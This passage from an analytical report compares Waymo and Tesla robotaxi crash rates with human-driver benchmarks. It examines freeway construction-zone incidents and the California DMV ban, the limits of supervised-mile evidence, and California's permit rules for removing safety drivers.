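| Area | IIHS, police-reportable crashes | Difference | Waymo, injury crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
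| Phoenix | 1.10 against 4.63 | −76% | 0.56 against 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 against 4.01 | −71% | 0.86 against 2.49 | −65% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 against 2.40 | −35% | 0.67 against 6.71 | −90% |
| Austin | 3.60 against 3.48 | +3% | 0.52 against 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | not studied | | 0.81 against 6.44 | −87% |

The IIHS figure for Austin is almost meaningless because it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there.

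San Francisco is Waymo's best result among the four cities in one analysis and close to its worst in the other. In Waymo's data, its crash rate varies little from city to city while the human benchmark varies by a factor of more than three, so most of the disagreement between the analyses must come from the benchmark.

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS counted 1.28 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers around San Francisco. Correcting for unreported crashes raises this to about 1.9, still far below Waymo's human benchmark of 6.71. The same correction brings the IIHS figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles to within a few per cent of Waymo's benchmarks. For San Francisco, IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, although Waymo mostly drove in the city itself during those years. Waymo used county data and gave extra weight to the busiest parts.

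For San Francisco, Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a dense city centre has more crashes per mile than a suburb. But the overall comparison then depends heavily on the benchmark rate for San Francisco, which accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and about 54% of the injury crashes that its benchmark predicts.

At the IIHS human injury rates, human drivers would have had about 380 injury crashes over Waymo's latest mileage in the four cities that both cover. Waymo's cars had about 175, or 54% fewer. With the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction is 68%. Both reductions are probably underestimates, because they compare Waymo's driving on city streets with human driving on quieter suburban ones. Waymo's cars therefore still have fewer injury crashes than human drivers under a much less favourable benchmark, but the 82% figure is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

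### Which types of crash driverless cars have

Jang compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. The comparison can therefore include companies that keep their mileage private, but it cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Jang used a language model to sort the written descriptions in federal crash reports into standard types. The comparison covers 2021 to 2024 and uses a national sample of police-reported crashes for human drivers.

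Under every definition of a reportable crash, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the driverless share was less than half the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was at most 56% of the human share. Both findings fit the large reductions in Waymo's intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

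Rear-end crashes allow a cleaner comparison because each one between two human drivers has one who strikes and one who is struck, so human drivers strike and get struck equally often on average. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice in 50 million miles, 91% less often than human drivers. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but there were only 13 such crashes, so the difference could be chance.

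A low ratio could also mean that the cars brake abruptly and get hit more often. Jang looked for signs of this and found none, since driverless cars were stationary in rear-end crashes about as often as human-driven ones. The IIHS figures also suggest that this isn't happening, because abrupt braking should have raised the rate at which other cars hit Waymos.

Jang also found problems with relying on crash descriptions that companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model classified only seven that way from the company's description. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end test. The descriptions also failed to mention airbag deployment in 18% of the crashes where it occurred. Teoh and colleagues took airbag deployments from a separate field in the federal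 data, so this omission did not affect them, but their other judgements relied on the same kind of text.

### Objections to the comparison

Nobody outside Waymo audits its mileage for these studies, and an inflated total would make every crash rate look better. But Waymo would have to have overstated its miles by a factor of more than five to cancel the reduction in injury crashes. Hiding crashes would be risky because federal law requires the company to report them and NHTSA can investigate. A modest overstatement of mileage would be harder to detect. California now requires mileage reports, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, and these should provide a partial check.

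Another objection is that Waymo drives on easier roads. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are concerned that the cars operate only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Removing freeways from the human data only partly corrects for this. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. A fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, while none of Waymo's did.

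Waymo replies that it weights its benchmark by location, which captures many differences between streets. It may not capture all of them, since a fast road and a quiet side street can be in the same small area. Slower streets don't necessarily have fewer crashes per mile, because they have more junctions and pedestrians. But crashes on them are less likely to be fatal, so the objection matters most for severe outcomes.

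Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to compare death rates, and it publishes no separate fatality comparison. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles in the areas studied were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six over 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports three crashes involving serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, leaving aside any for which it could not get the police report. If Waymo's cars had the same fatal crash rate as human drivers, there would still be a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes, so the record is encouraging but falls short of the usual standard of proof.

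Waymo also cites a study that simulated fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software in place of the drivers involved. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software would not repeat some common human mistakes, such as speeding. But the study included only crashes that human drivers had, so it cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

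Empty trips bias injury comparisons in favor of robotaxis, because a car on its way to pick somebody up has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty when they crashed. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is aboard, fell by the same 82%.

Waymo's injury-crash rate is lower partly because some of its robotaxis drive empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. Among the more serious driverless crashes that Jang examined, someone was hurt in 44% of those with an occupied robotaxi and 14% of those with an empty one, or 28% overall. If every robotaxi had been occupied and injuries had risen in proportion, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 72%. The unadjusted figure is better for estimating a city's total injuries, since those injuries were in fact avoided,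 but the adjusted one is more useful to a passenger deciding whether to ride.

Remote assistance makes it harder to tell how much of the driverless crash rate reflects the software. Waymo argues that remote help has been part of the design from the start and that outside auditors found its programme in line with good practice. That is a sufficient answer for judging the whole service, because passengers get the software and the remote staff together, but the comparison with human drivers is weaker evidence about the software alone. Remote staff probably prevent few sudden collisions, since someone advising from an office can hardly react within a second or two. They may well prevent crashes that would develop more slowly, for example by helping a stuck car leave a blocked lane.

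Waymo's crash figures don't include how often its cars request remote help, so nobody can use them to estimate how much that help affects the crash rate. Federal reports are not much use either, because they put staff who advise a car and staff who drive it remotely in the same category. If Waymo assigned many more cars to each remote worker, its past crash record would be a less reliable guide to its future crash rate.

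The figures also cover only collisions that involve contact with the Waymo. They include a crash in which another car hits a Waymo stopped in a traffic lane, but not one in which the other car swerves to avoid the Waymo and hits a tree, because police data on human drivers usually leave out vehicles that made no contact. Incidents without a collision, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance or driving past a line of traffic cones, don't affect the crash rate, however dangerous they are.

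Robotaxis could also cause harm by adding traffic. Whether they increase crashes depends on what each trip replaces. A robotaxi ride that replaces a ride in a human-driven car would have to be more than five times as long to cause as many injury crashes. One that replaces a trip on a bus that runs anyway adds some risk, however well the software drives. Waymo is therefore wrong to argue that its service would cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total mileage by more than 80%, an increase it considers unrealistic. Teoh and colleagues also warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit.

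### Why the record did not carry over to freeways

Waymo's low injury rate seems to have carried over from one city to another. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, even though the company arrived in Austin and Atlanta much later than in Phoenix. These cities pose broadly similar problems, such as junctions, parked cars and pedestrians, and none gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies.

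The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in federal records of Waymo cars entering closed freeway ramps or lanes, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs closing the ramps. In some of the Bay Area incidents, the cars entered closed lanes because the software prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo issued a recall and later resumed freeway service, starting with Phoenix.

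The problem then came back. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of a Waymo trying to get past police who were holding back traffic.

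On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered construction zones, which the DMV called an imminent hazard to public safety. The order applied only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides elsewhere. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on ordinary streets continued.

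The injury figures describe different roads, so none of this contradicts them. But after hundreds of millions of miles on city streets, the software was evidently still not prepared for every kind of freeway closure. A car that misses a closure sign on a freeway may come upon road workers at 65 miles an hour, when its stopping distance is several times what it would be at 30. The crash rate could not have given much warning of this, because a car can enter a closure many times before it hits anyone.

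Because the problem came back after a recall, the first fix also seems not to have covered enough kinds of closure, which vary in their signs, cones and lane layouts.

The DMV says it will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. In the meantime, the company plans to continue freeway testing with trained specialists aboard, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo's miles on California's freeways are therefore supervised again.

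## Tesla: from customer-supervised miles to driverless robotaxis

When Tesla began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026, its customers had supervised Full Self-Driving (FSD) for more than 7 billion miles. No other developer had a supervised record that large, so Tesla is the best test of whether such a record can justify removing the driver.

Tesla has separate crash records for customers supervising FSD in their own cars, robotaxis with a safety monitor, and robotaxis with no driver or safety monitor on board. The cars, the streets and the kinds of crash counted differ between the records, so a combined total would be meaningless.

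### How Tesla counts its customers' crashes

Tesla's safety reports give the average distance between collisions. As Koopman explains in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the cars report severe crashes automatically, mostly when an airbag or a similar single-use device goes off. Tesla calls these major collisions and counts them regardless of fault. It attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, because drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take control.

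In November 2025, Tesla reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles of supervised FSD in North America, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). The FSD figure in the table is from May 2026, as reported by Electrek. The table's other figures are from February, as reported in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

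| Who was driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| FSD with the owner supervising | 5.3 million |
| People driving Teslas with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| People driving Teslas without them | 855,000 |
| Tesla's estimate for all US drivers | 660,000 |

FSD's figure is eight times the national one, and by November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times, according to Motorhead. But Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, go more than three times as far as the national average when people drive them manually.

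The national figure also includes a broader range of crashes. Tesla divided all the miles Americans drive by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. It chose the federal database of these crashes because they were the closest in severity to major collisions. But cars often need towing after crashes in which no airbag went off, and the database counts every vehicle involved, including any that drove away. If a Tesla on FSD disables another car and the Tesla's airbags don't go off, FSD's count stays the same, but the same crash between two other cars would add two vehicles to the national count.

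In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators point out that Tesla could have used federal data on airbag deployments. They also object that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla.

Tesla's national figure for minor collisions is even weaker, because it is an estimate. Tesla assumed that the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own manually driven cars held for the whole country.

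### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla rightly considers the comparison within its own fleet the most valid. In that comparison, FSD's advantage is a factor of about 2.4 rather than eight.

Part of that difference comes from the types of road. In 2025, 63% of FSD miles in cars with Tesla's newer hardware were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles in cars with active safety features. By Tesla's figures, manually driven cars have about three times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it. Manual drivers would therefore have about 17% fewer major collisions per mile on FSD's mix of roads, which reduces the factor to 2.0. *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, a blog post by the vendor Basenor, reports that Tesla's head of AI made a similar claim in July.

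Tesla's filing to European regulators compares the two by road type. FSD had 69% fewer major collisions on main through roads, 50% fewer on busy urban streets and 40% fewer on local access roads. Its advantage was smallest on local access roads, where many robotaxi trips begin and end.

Tesla acknowledges that these comparisons do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. Owners choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off in heavy rain, the most dangerous miles and their crashes count as manual driving. Koopman adds that people who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers or live in areas with better roads.

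Some crashes that FSD contributed to may also be missing from its record. If FSD makes a mistake and the owner takes over but crashes eight seconds later, Tesla doesn't attribute the crash to FSD, although the federal reporting rule uses a 30-second window. A crash that destroys the car's communications may never reach Tesla's database, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data.

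The report's data can't establish how much FSD helps, but FSD's advantage appears on every type of road, and the biases would have to be large to hide a serious increase in crashes among owners supervising it. Koopman's conclusion that the report contains nothing useful about how safe FSD is therefore goes slightly too far.

### The crashes that owners prevented

The main problem with using the record to justify driverless cars is that the owner was there to intervene, and none of these adjustments addresses that. Tesla itself argues in its European filing that low collision rates come from the whole arrangement, including the driver's ability to take over and the camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention.

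If the software alone would have *a* major collisions per million miles and owners prevent a fraction *c* of them, the supervised rate is *a*(1 − *c*), which is 0.19. People driving Teslas with active safety features have 0.45 major collisions per million miles. The software alone would match that rate if owners were preventing 58% of its major collisions, or 50% after the adjustment for roads. If owners prevent more than that, the software alone would be worse than a person driving the same kind of car.

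At a catch rate of 90%, the software alone would have 1.9 major collisions per million miles, about four times the rate of people driving Teslas and somewhat above Tesla's inflated national average. Nobody has published the catch rate of Tesla owners. On the Swedish test track, 72% of drivers avoided the obstacle, and Waymo's professional drivers prevented an estimated 81% to 90% of certain contacts. Neither figure applies directly to Tesla owners, but both make a catch rate above 58% quite plausible. Billions more supervised miles would make the supervised rate of 0.19 more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about the catch rate.

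### What federal reports add about customers' cars

Tesla's safety report has no separate figure for deaths. Federal crash reports record them, but combine FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on three more fatal crashes from these records.

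The raw count of four fatal crashes in a month is no evidence that supervised FSD is unusually deadly. Tesla's customers were probably driving around a billion FSD miles a month by then, and at the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about 11 people would die over that distance. The comparison is rough, because FSD miles are worldwide and the federal reports are not, and because the cars using FSD are mostly newer and have somebody watching.

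The descriptions of these crashes would be more useful than the count, since they could show whether the owner took over too late or not at all. Tesla redacts them as confidential business information, and the senators say no other company regularly does this.

### From Austin to six cities

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys, each with a safety monitor. It began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to Motorhead, although some cars still had one in March.

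James reports that by early September the service was running without monitors in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. On 3 September, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-door car with no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (NHTSA, 2026).

Tesla's driverless total grew from 380,000 miles on 22 July to over one million on 3 September and nearly two million by the end of September, eight times the total a quarter earlier, according to the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”*. Tesla announced its ambiguous total of 10 million "autonomous" miles on 2 December. By then the fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to a crowd-sourced tracker that Kothari cites, and the Cybercab was due to start in Miami on 10 December.

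### The record with a monitor aboard

For most of a year, Tesla redacted the description of every robotaxi crash it reported. In May 2026 it released the descriptions of all 17 crashes that occurred between July 2025 and March 2026, each with a monitor in the car. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces the descriptions.

In eight of the 17, somebody else ran into the robotaxi, usually while it was stopped. For example, a pedicab clipped its mirror at a red light, and a city bus sideswiped it while turning. In five, the software drove the car into something that wasn't moving: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. In two, a remote employee was driving. In the other two, a dog ran into a car's front bumper, and a car hit a kerb after a tyre punctured. The only injury that needed hospital treatment was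 to a monitor whose car was moving forward at 2 miles an hour when an SUV hit it from behind.

The descriptions make Tesla's record look better than the bare count did, so redacting them probably hurt its reputation. But they also show a perception problem, because a car moving at 6 miles an hour should be able to detect a chain across an entrance, even if hitting it does little damage.

Fortune (2026) compared the first 14 of these crashes with an estimated 800,000 miles of driving, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash four times as often. This comparison is unfair to Tesla, in much the same way that Tesla's national comparison is unfair to other drivers, because the benchmark leaves out very minor contact. Tesla's filing describes low-severity collisions as ones that nearly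 set off the airbags, so a pedicab brushing a stationary car's mirror would not count.

Tesla is better compared with other supervised fleets that had to file federal reports. Its 14 crashes in 800,000 miles come to 17.5 per million, with an interval of roughly 10 to 29. Chen and Shladover found 15.7 per million for four companies with safety drivers in San Francisco. Tesla's rate looks ordinary, but by the time its service opened, federal rules no longer required reports of the very slightest contacts, so the same number of reports now implies somewhat more serious crashes. The number of crashes the monitors prevented is unknown, and the software's crash rate without them could be much higher.

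### "Zero notable incidents"

According to Compton, Tesla's head of AI said in July 2026 that the driverless fleet had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". Federal crash reports have no "notable" category. Motorhead counted three driverless crashes a month in those reports from May to July, so at least six had happened before the statement, and Tesla's claim can be true only if none of them was notable.

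That may be fair, because a fleet can have several minor crashes without a serious one. But Tesla can decide afterwards which crashes the word covers. People outside the company could check a claim such as "no injuries" or "no airbag deployments".

Even if there really was no serious crash in 380,000 miles, Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic rules out only rates above 7.9 per million miles, with 95% confidence. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with that crash rate would still have a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

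Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in federal reports through the end of September, and 43 robotaxi crashes in all. The total is consistent with the figure of over 40 in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

| Robotaxi record | Miles | Reported crashes | Crashes per million miles | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a monitor, to early 2026 | 0.8 million (estimate) | 14 | 17.5 | 10 to 29 |
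| Driverless, to September 2026 | nearly 2 million | 24 | 12 | 8 to 18 |

Removing the monitors therefore did not cause an obvious jump in reported crashes. The intervals overlap too much to show an improvement, and the mileage with monitors is only an estimate.

Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have been growing faster than miles, but Tesla's mileage suggests the opposite for its driverless cars. If their total mileage grew eightfold to two million during the third quarter, they had driven about 250,000 miles by the end of June, with six reported crashes, or 24 per million miles. In the third quarter, they had 18 more in about 1.75 million miles, or 10 per million. The drop could be chance, but there is no sign that safety was getting worse.

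There is less evidence on injuries, and some of it conflicts. Motorhead lists one driverless crash in September that sent somebody to hospital. Loynds describes a Cybercab crash in Austin at 5 miles an hour with a similar outcome, but does not make clear whether anyone was supervising. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* attributes both of the Cybercab's injury crashes to faster test runs with a driver. Four of the Cybercab's eight reported crashes involved such test cars, which have a steering wheel and pedals and belong in neither row of the table.

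If the driverless fleet had one injury crash in two million miles, the 95% upper bound on its injury crash rate is about 2.4 per million miles. That is below Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin but above its Phoenix benchmark of 1.95. The record is mildly encouraging, but whether it beats human drivers depends on the city used for comparison, and Tesla hasn't said how its miles divide between cities.

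No one can calculate a crash rate from the 10 million miles that Tesla announced in December either, because the crash count ends in September and most of those miles came later. Dividing the 24 crashes by that total would give a misleadingly low rate of 2.4 per million miles.

### Crashes with a remote employee driving

Tesla allows remote staff to drive a robotaxi at up to 10 miles an hour. According to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), the company told lawmakers that this lets it move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive.

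In July 2025, a monitor in Austin asked for help because the car would not go forward. A remote employee took over, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026, another remote employee drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. The third known case, in Houston, happened at 2 miles an hour and caused only minor damage. Electrek (2026) reports that it was the first case in which Tesla listed a remote driver in the field federal reports provide for this. Motorhead has since counted five such cases.

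Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this is true by definition, because companies file these reports only when there is a crash. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many takeovers ended safely, so the five crashes cannot show how risky remote driving is.

Remote driving affects what the driverless record measures. At most three of the 24 driverless crashes had a remote driver, so excluding them would barely change the crash rate. As with Waymo's remote help, the larger effect may be the crashes it prevented. Tesla could settle this by publishing how often and how far its remote staff drive.

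### The case for Tesla's approach

Tesla's best defence is that customers' miles expose rare failures that a small fleet would take years to encounter, and that it moved to driverless service in stages. Neither point depends on the customers' crash rate. Tesla ran the software in robotaxis with monitors, removed them gradually, and added cars while the driverless crashes stayed mostly minor. It also kept an 11 p.m. curfew on its driverless Cybercabs in Austin before it allowed rides around the clock. Starting with few cars and adding more as safe miles accumulate is the approach that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini set out mathematically.

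On this view, supervised miles justify only a small first step, and each later step requires evidence from driverless miles. Tesla also argues that FSD's Level 2 classification describes who is responsible for the driving, not what the software can do. This reading of the SAE standard is correct, so a customer's car could in principle run software that is ready to drive unsupervised.

Tesla has also run structured tests of FSD on fixed routes in six European cities. The software encountered features such as crosswalks and traffic lights more than 230,000 times without a safety-critical event. This is useful evidence about routine driving, but it is still statistically consistent with a rate as high as one such event per 77,000 encounters. If a city mile contains five encounters, that is about one event every 15,000 miles. FSD also failed about 1% of its roundabout tests, though none of those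 failures was safety-critical by Tesla's definition.

### The case against it

Tesla has not published an analysis that connects its supervised record to its driverless one. Waymo, by contrast, simulated what would have happened after each takeover and published the results while its driverless fleet was still small. James notes that Tesla has released no detailed safety or disengagement data for its driverless service, so outsiders have had to rely on owners' flawed logs of interventions. Without the catch rate, or a list of the crashes that owners and monitors prevented, Tesla's billions of supervised miles cannot show that the software was ready.

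The customer miles were also driven with different software from the robotaxis'. Motorhead describes the robotaxis' version as a modified FSD, presumably a safer one. That may well be true, but the customer record applies to the robotaxis only if the modifications didn't make the software less safe. The Cybercab is also a different car from the ones customers drove.

Tesla's customers passed Musk's threshold of 10 billion supervised miles in May 2026, but they still have to watch the road. In October, Tesla promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars for 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). Making them wait is reasonable, because customers drive everywhere and robotaxis stay within areas Tesla has chosen. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mileage total makes the software ready.

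Seven former data labellers who reviewed Tesla's recordings said they would not trust FSD to drive them, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2026). Some of Tesla's labellers reviewed failures as part of their job, so their impression of how often FSD fails is probably too pessimistic. Their accounts are more reliable on the kinds of failure, which included nearly hitting children and failing to avoid a construction zone, according to the senators' letter.

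Crash counts can also miss dangerous behaviour. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence so far is three videos, and the agency lists no crashes. A fleet could speed past schools for millions of miles before it hit a child, so a clean crash record would be weak evidence against the allegation.

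The most serious objection is to the pace of Tesla's expansion. Going from 250,000 driverless miles to two million in three months is sensible only if somebody checks the severe crashes at each stage, and outsiders can't do that because Tesla doesn't publish monthly mileage or a breakdown by city.

Tesla's fleet may now have driven enough miles for its crash rate to be compared with those of human drivers and Waymo. The human benchmark that Waymo uses is about 1.6 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles. At that rate, the expected number over 10 million driverless miles is about 16, compared with about three at Waymo's rate. If all of Tesla's 10 million miles were driverless, its number of such crashes would already be good evidence of which rate its fleet is closer to.

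## How developers and regulators decide to remove the safety driver

When a developer first sends a car out with nobody in it, the car has no driverless record, so somebody has to approve the trip on other evidence. A good crash record from supervised driving isn't enough by itself, because it leaves out the crashes that safety drivers prevented.

Regulators in other industries also have to approve systems before anyone can measure how safe they are. In civil aviation, as Bishop and colleagues explain, the chance of a catastrophic failure must be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. No affordable amount of testing could demonstrate a rate that low before an aircraft enters service. Western aviation regulators therefore check that software developers followed demanding engineering practices, rather than asking for statistical proof that the software is free of dangerous design faults.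 Britain's nuclear regulator wants evidence of good engineering plus independent checks, including statistical testing, but it usually applies this approach to systems that are only one of several layers of protection.

Neither approach transfers easily to autonomous vehicles. Neural networks do much of the driving, and the established methods for verifying conventional software don't work well on them. Removing the safety driver also removes the car's most versatile safeguard. Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence and make a judgement.

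### Waymo's readiness process

Waymo moves from manual to supervised to driverless operation in each new area, and the last step requires a formal decision that the car is ready. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, each decision covers one software configuration on one type of vehicle, for one service in one operational design domain, so a car approved for suburban streets in Phoenix needs a separate approval to drive on freeways without a safety driver.

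The decision draws on three kinds of testing, which answer different questions.

- **Simulation** shows what the software would do in a very large number of situations, including ones too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road. The results depend on how realistic the simulated people and vehicles are.
- **Closed-course tests** show whether the real car does what engineers expect, including when a part fails. Waymo orders vehicles with backup brakes and steering and tests how they perform both normally and with a fault. In a supervised car, a person could help if the main brakes failed, but a driverless car has only the backup.
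- **Supervised driving on public roads** shows which situations come up in the area where the car will work, how often they do, and how the software handles them. With counterfactual simulation of the takeovers, it also gives a forecast of the driverless crash rate.

Engineers can use each kind of test to correct the others. If a safety driver takes over because the car is drifting towards a cyclist, they can simulate the scene with the cyclist at different speeds, then check on a closed course that the car brakes as it did in the simulation.

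Waymo judges the software on whether it avoids crashes, obeys traffic rules and completes trips without a driver. The last criterion is easy to overlook in supervised testing, because a safety driver can move a stuck car out of the way. A stuck car with no driver may block a lane until somebody arrives.

Waymo reviews safety questions about a planned launch at several levels, up to a board of executives from its safety, engineering and product teams. It approves the launch if it finds no "unreasonable risks to safety", and it looks most closely when it is about to remove the safety driver. The published description sets no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't use it to check a decision. Some board members also have a commercial interest in launching.

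Waymo's low injury rate since then suggests that its judgement was good. But Cruise also judged its cars ready to drive alone, and their software still contained the fault that made one of them drag a pedestrian. A company's confidence in its own process is therefore weak evidence that its cars are ready until it has results from driverless operation.

Waymo went back to safety drivers when it started in Munich in 2026, despite having driven hundreds of millions of driverless miles in the United States. That record is good evidence that the software can detect a cyclist or stop for a red light, but much weaker evidence that it can handle German road signs and priority rules, which the cars had not encountered before. The company also planned to put specialists back in its cars on California's freeways after the November 2026 order. In both cases, Waymo treated the new conditions as something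 it still had to test, although the software had an excellent driverless record elsewhere.

### What a safety case adds

In a safety case, a developer has to explain why its test results show that the car is safe. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this robotaxi is acceptably safe without a driver in central Phoenix", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

Suppose one of the smaller claims is that the car will rarely injure anyone, and the evidence is 10 million supervised miles with no serious injury. A reviewer can see that this evidence supports the claim only if safety drivers prevented few serious crashes. The developer must therefore add that as a separate claim and support it, perhaps with simulations of every takeover. If the developer can't support it, the argument fails, however many miles the fleet has driven.

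UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating such arguments for vehicles at Level 3 and above. The safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories produced it with the company Edge Case Research. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes the standard as requiring goals and evidence-based arguments that the car meets them, without prescribing a technology or a design process. The overall goal is an "acceptably safe" car, because no form of transport is free of risk.

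This flexibility lets the standard cover very different designs, but it also means that two developers could both follow UL 4600 and have cars with very different crash rates. The quality of a safety case depends on how well people look for flaws in it, because the developer who writes it has an incentive to present the evidence favourably.

Bishop and colleagues note that under UL 4600, the developer also updates the safety case with feedback from actual operation. For example, if a safety case assumed that cars would recognise closed freeway ramps, the first car to drive into one would show that the assumption was wrong, even if nobody was hurt.

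### California's three permits

Until 2018, California allowed developers to test autonomous vehicles only with an approved driver, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). The state now issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which includes commercial service. The rules it adopted in April 2026 set a minimum mileage for moving from each stage to the next.

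| What the company wants to do | Test miles needed first, cars | Test miles needed first, heavy trucks | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start driverless testing | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver | Not listed |
| Start driverless deployment | 50,000 driverless | 500,000 driverless | Required |
| Extend driverless testing, such as to a new area | 25,000 with a safety driver | 250,000 with a safety driver | Not listed |
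| Extend deployment | 25,000 of either kind | 250,000 of either kind | Updated version required |

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* sets the requirements for testing, and a companion order sets those for deployment. Together they require a car to complete at least 100,000 test miles before driverless deployment, half with a safety driver and half without. Trucks may drive up to 80% of their miles in each stage outside California. Vehicles with a top speed of 20 to 25 miles an hour need only 10,000 miles in each stage.

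A company's test miles must cover the whole operational design domain. When it applies for driverless testing, the company must report its total autonomous mileage and the past year's crashes, hard braking and system failures that led a safety driver to take over. It must also explain how the car will stop safely if the software can no longer drive, and certify that remote staff can communicate with the car.

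The rules set no maximum for crashes or failures. The department can ask for more information and can refuse a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules don't define this term.

Fifty thousand miles is very little evidence of safety. Ten cars driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in 50 days. By Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, driving 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only rates above 60 crashes per million miles. A fleet that crashed as often as Cruise's cars did in their first million driverless miles would have about a one in six chance of covering 50,000 miles without a collision. A fault that causes a serious crash once in 10 million miles would have only a 0.5% chance of causing one within 50,000 miles.

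The minimum is still useful because it stops a company from removing the driver with almost no experience of local roads, but reaching it is not evidence that the car is ready.

Only miles driven under a California testing permit count towards the 50,000-mile minimum for cars, so the 10 billion miles that Tesla's customers have supervised don't count. Tesla must have learned far more from those miles than it could from 50,000, but only a permit lets the state require trained drivers and reports of what went wrong.

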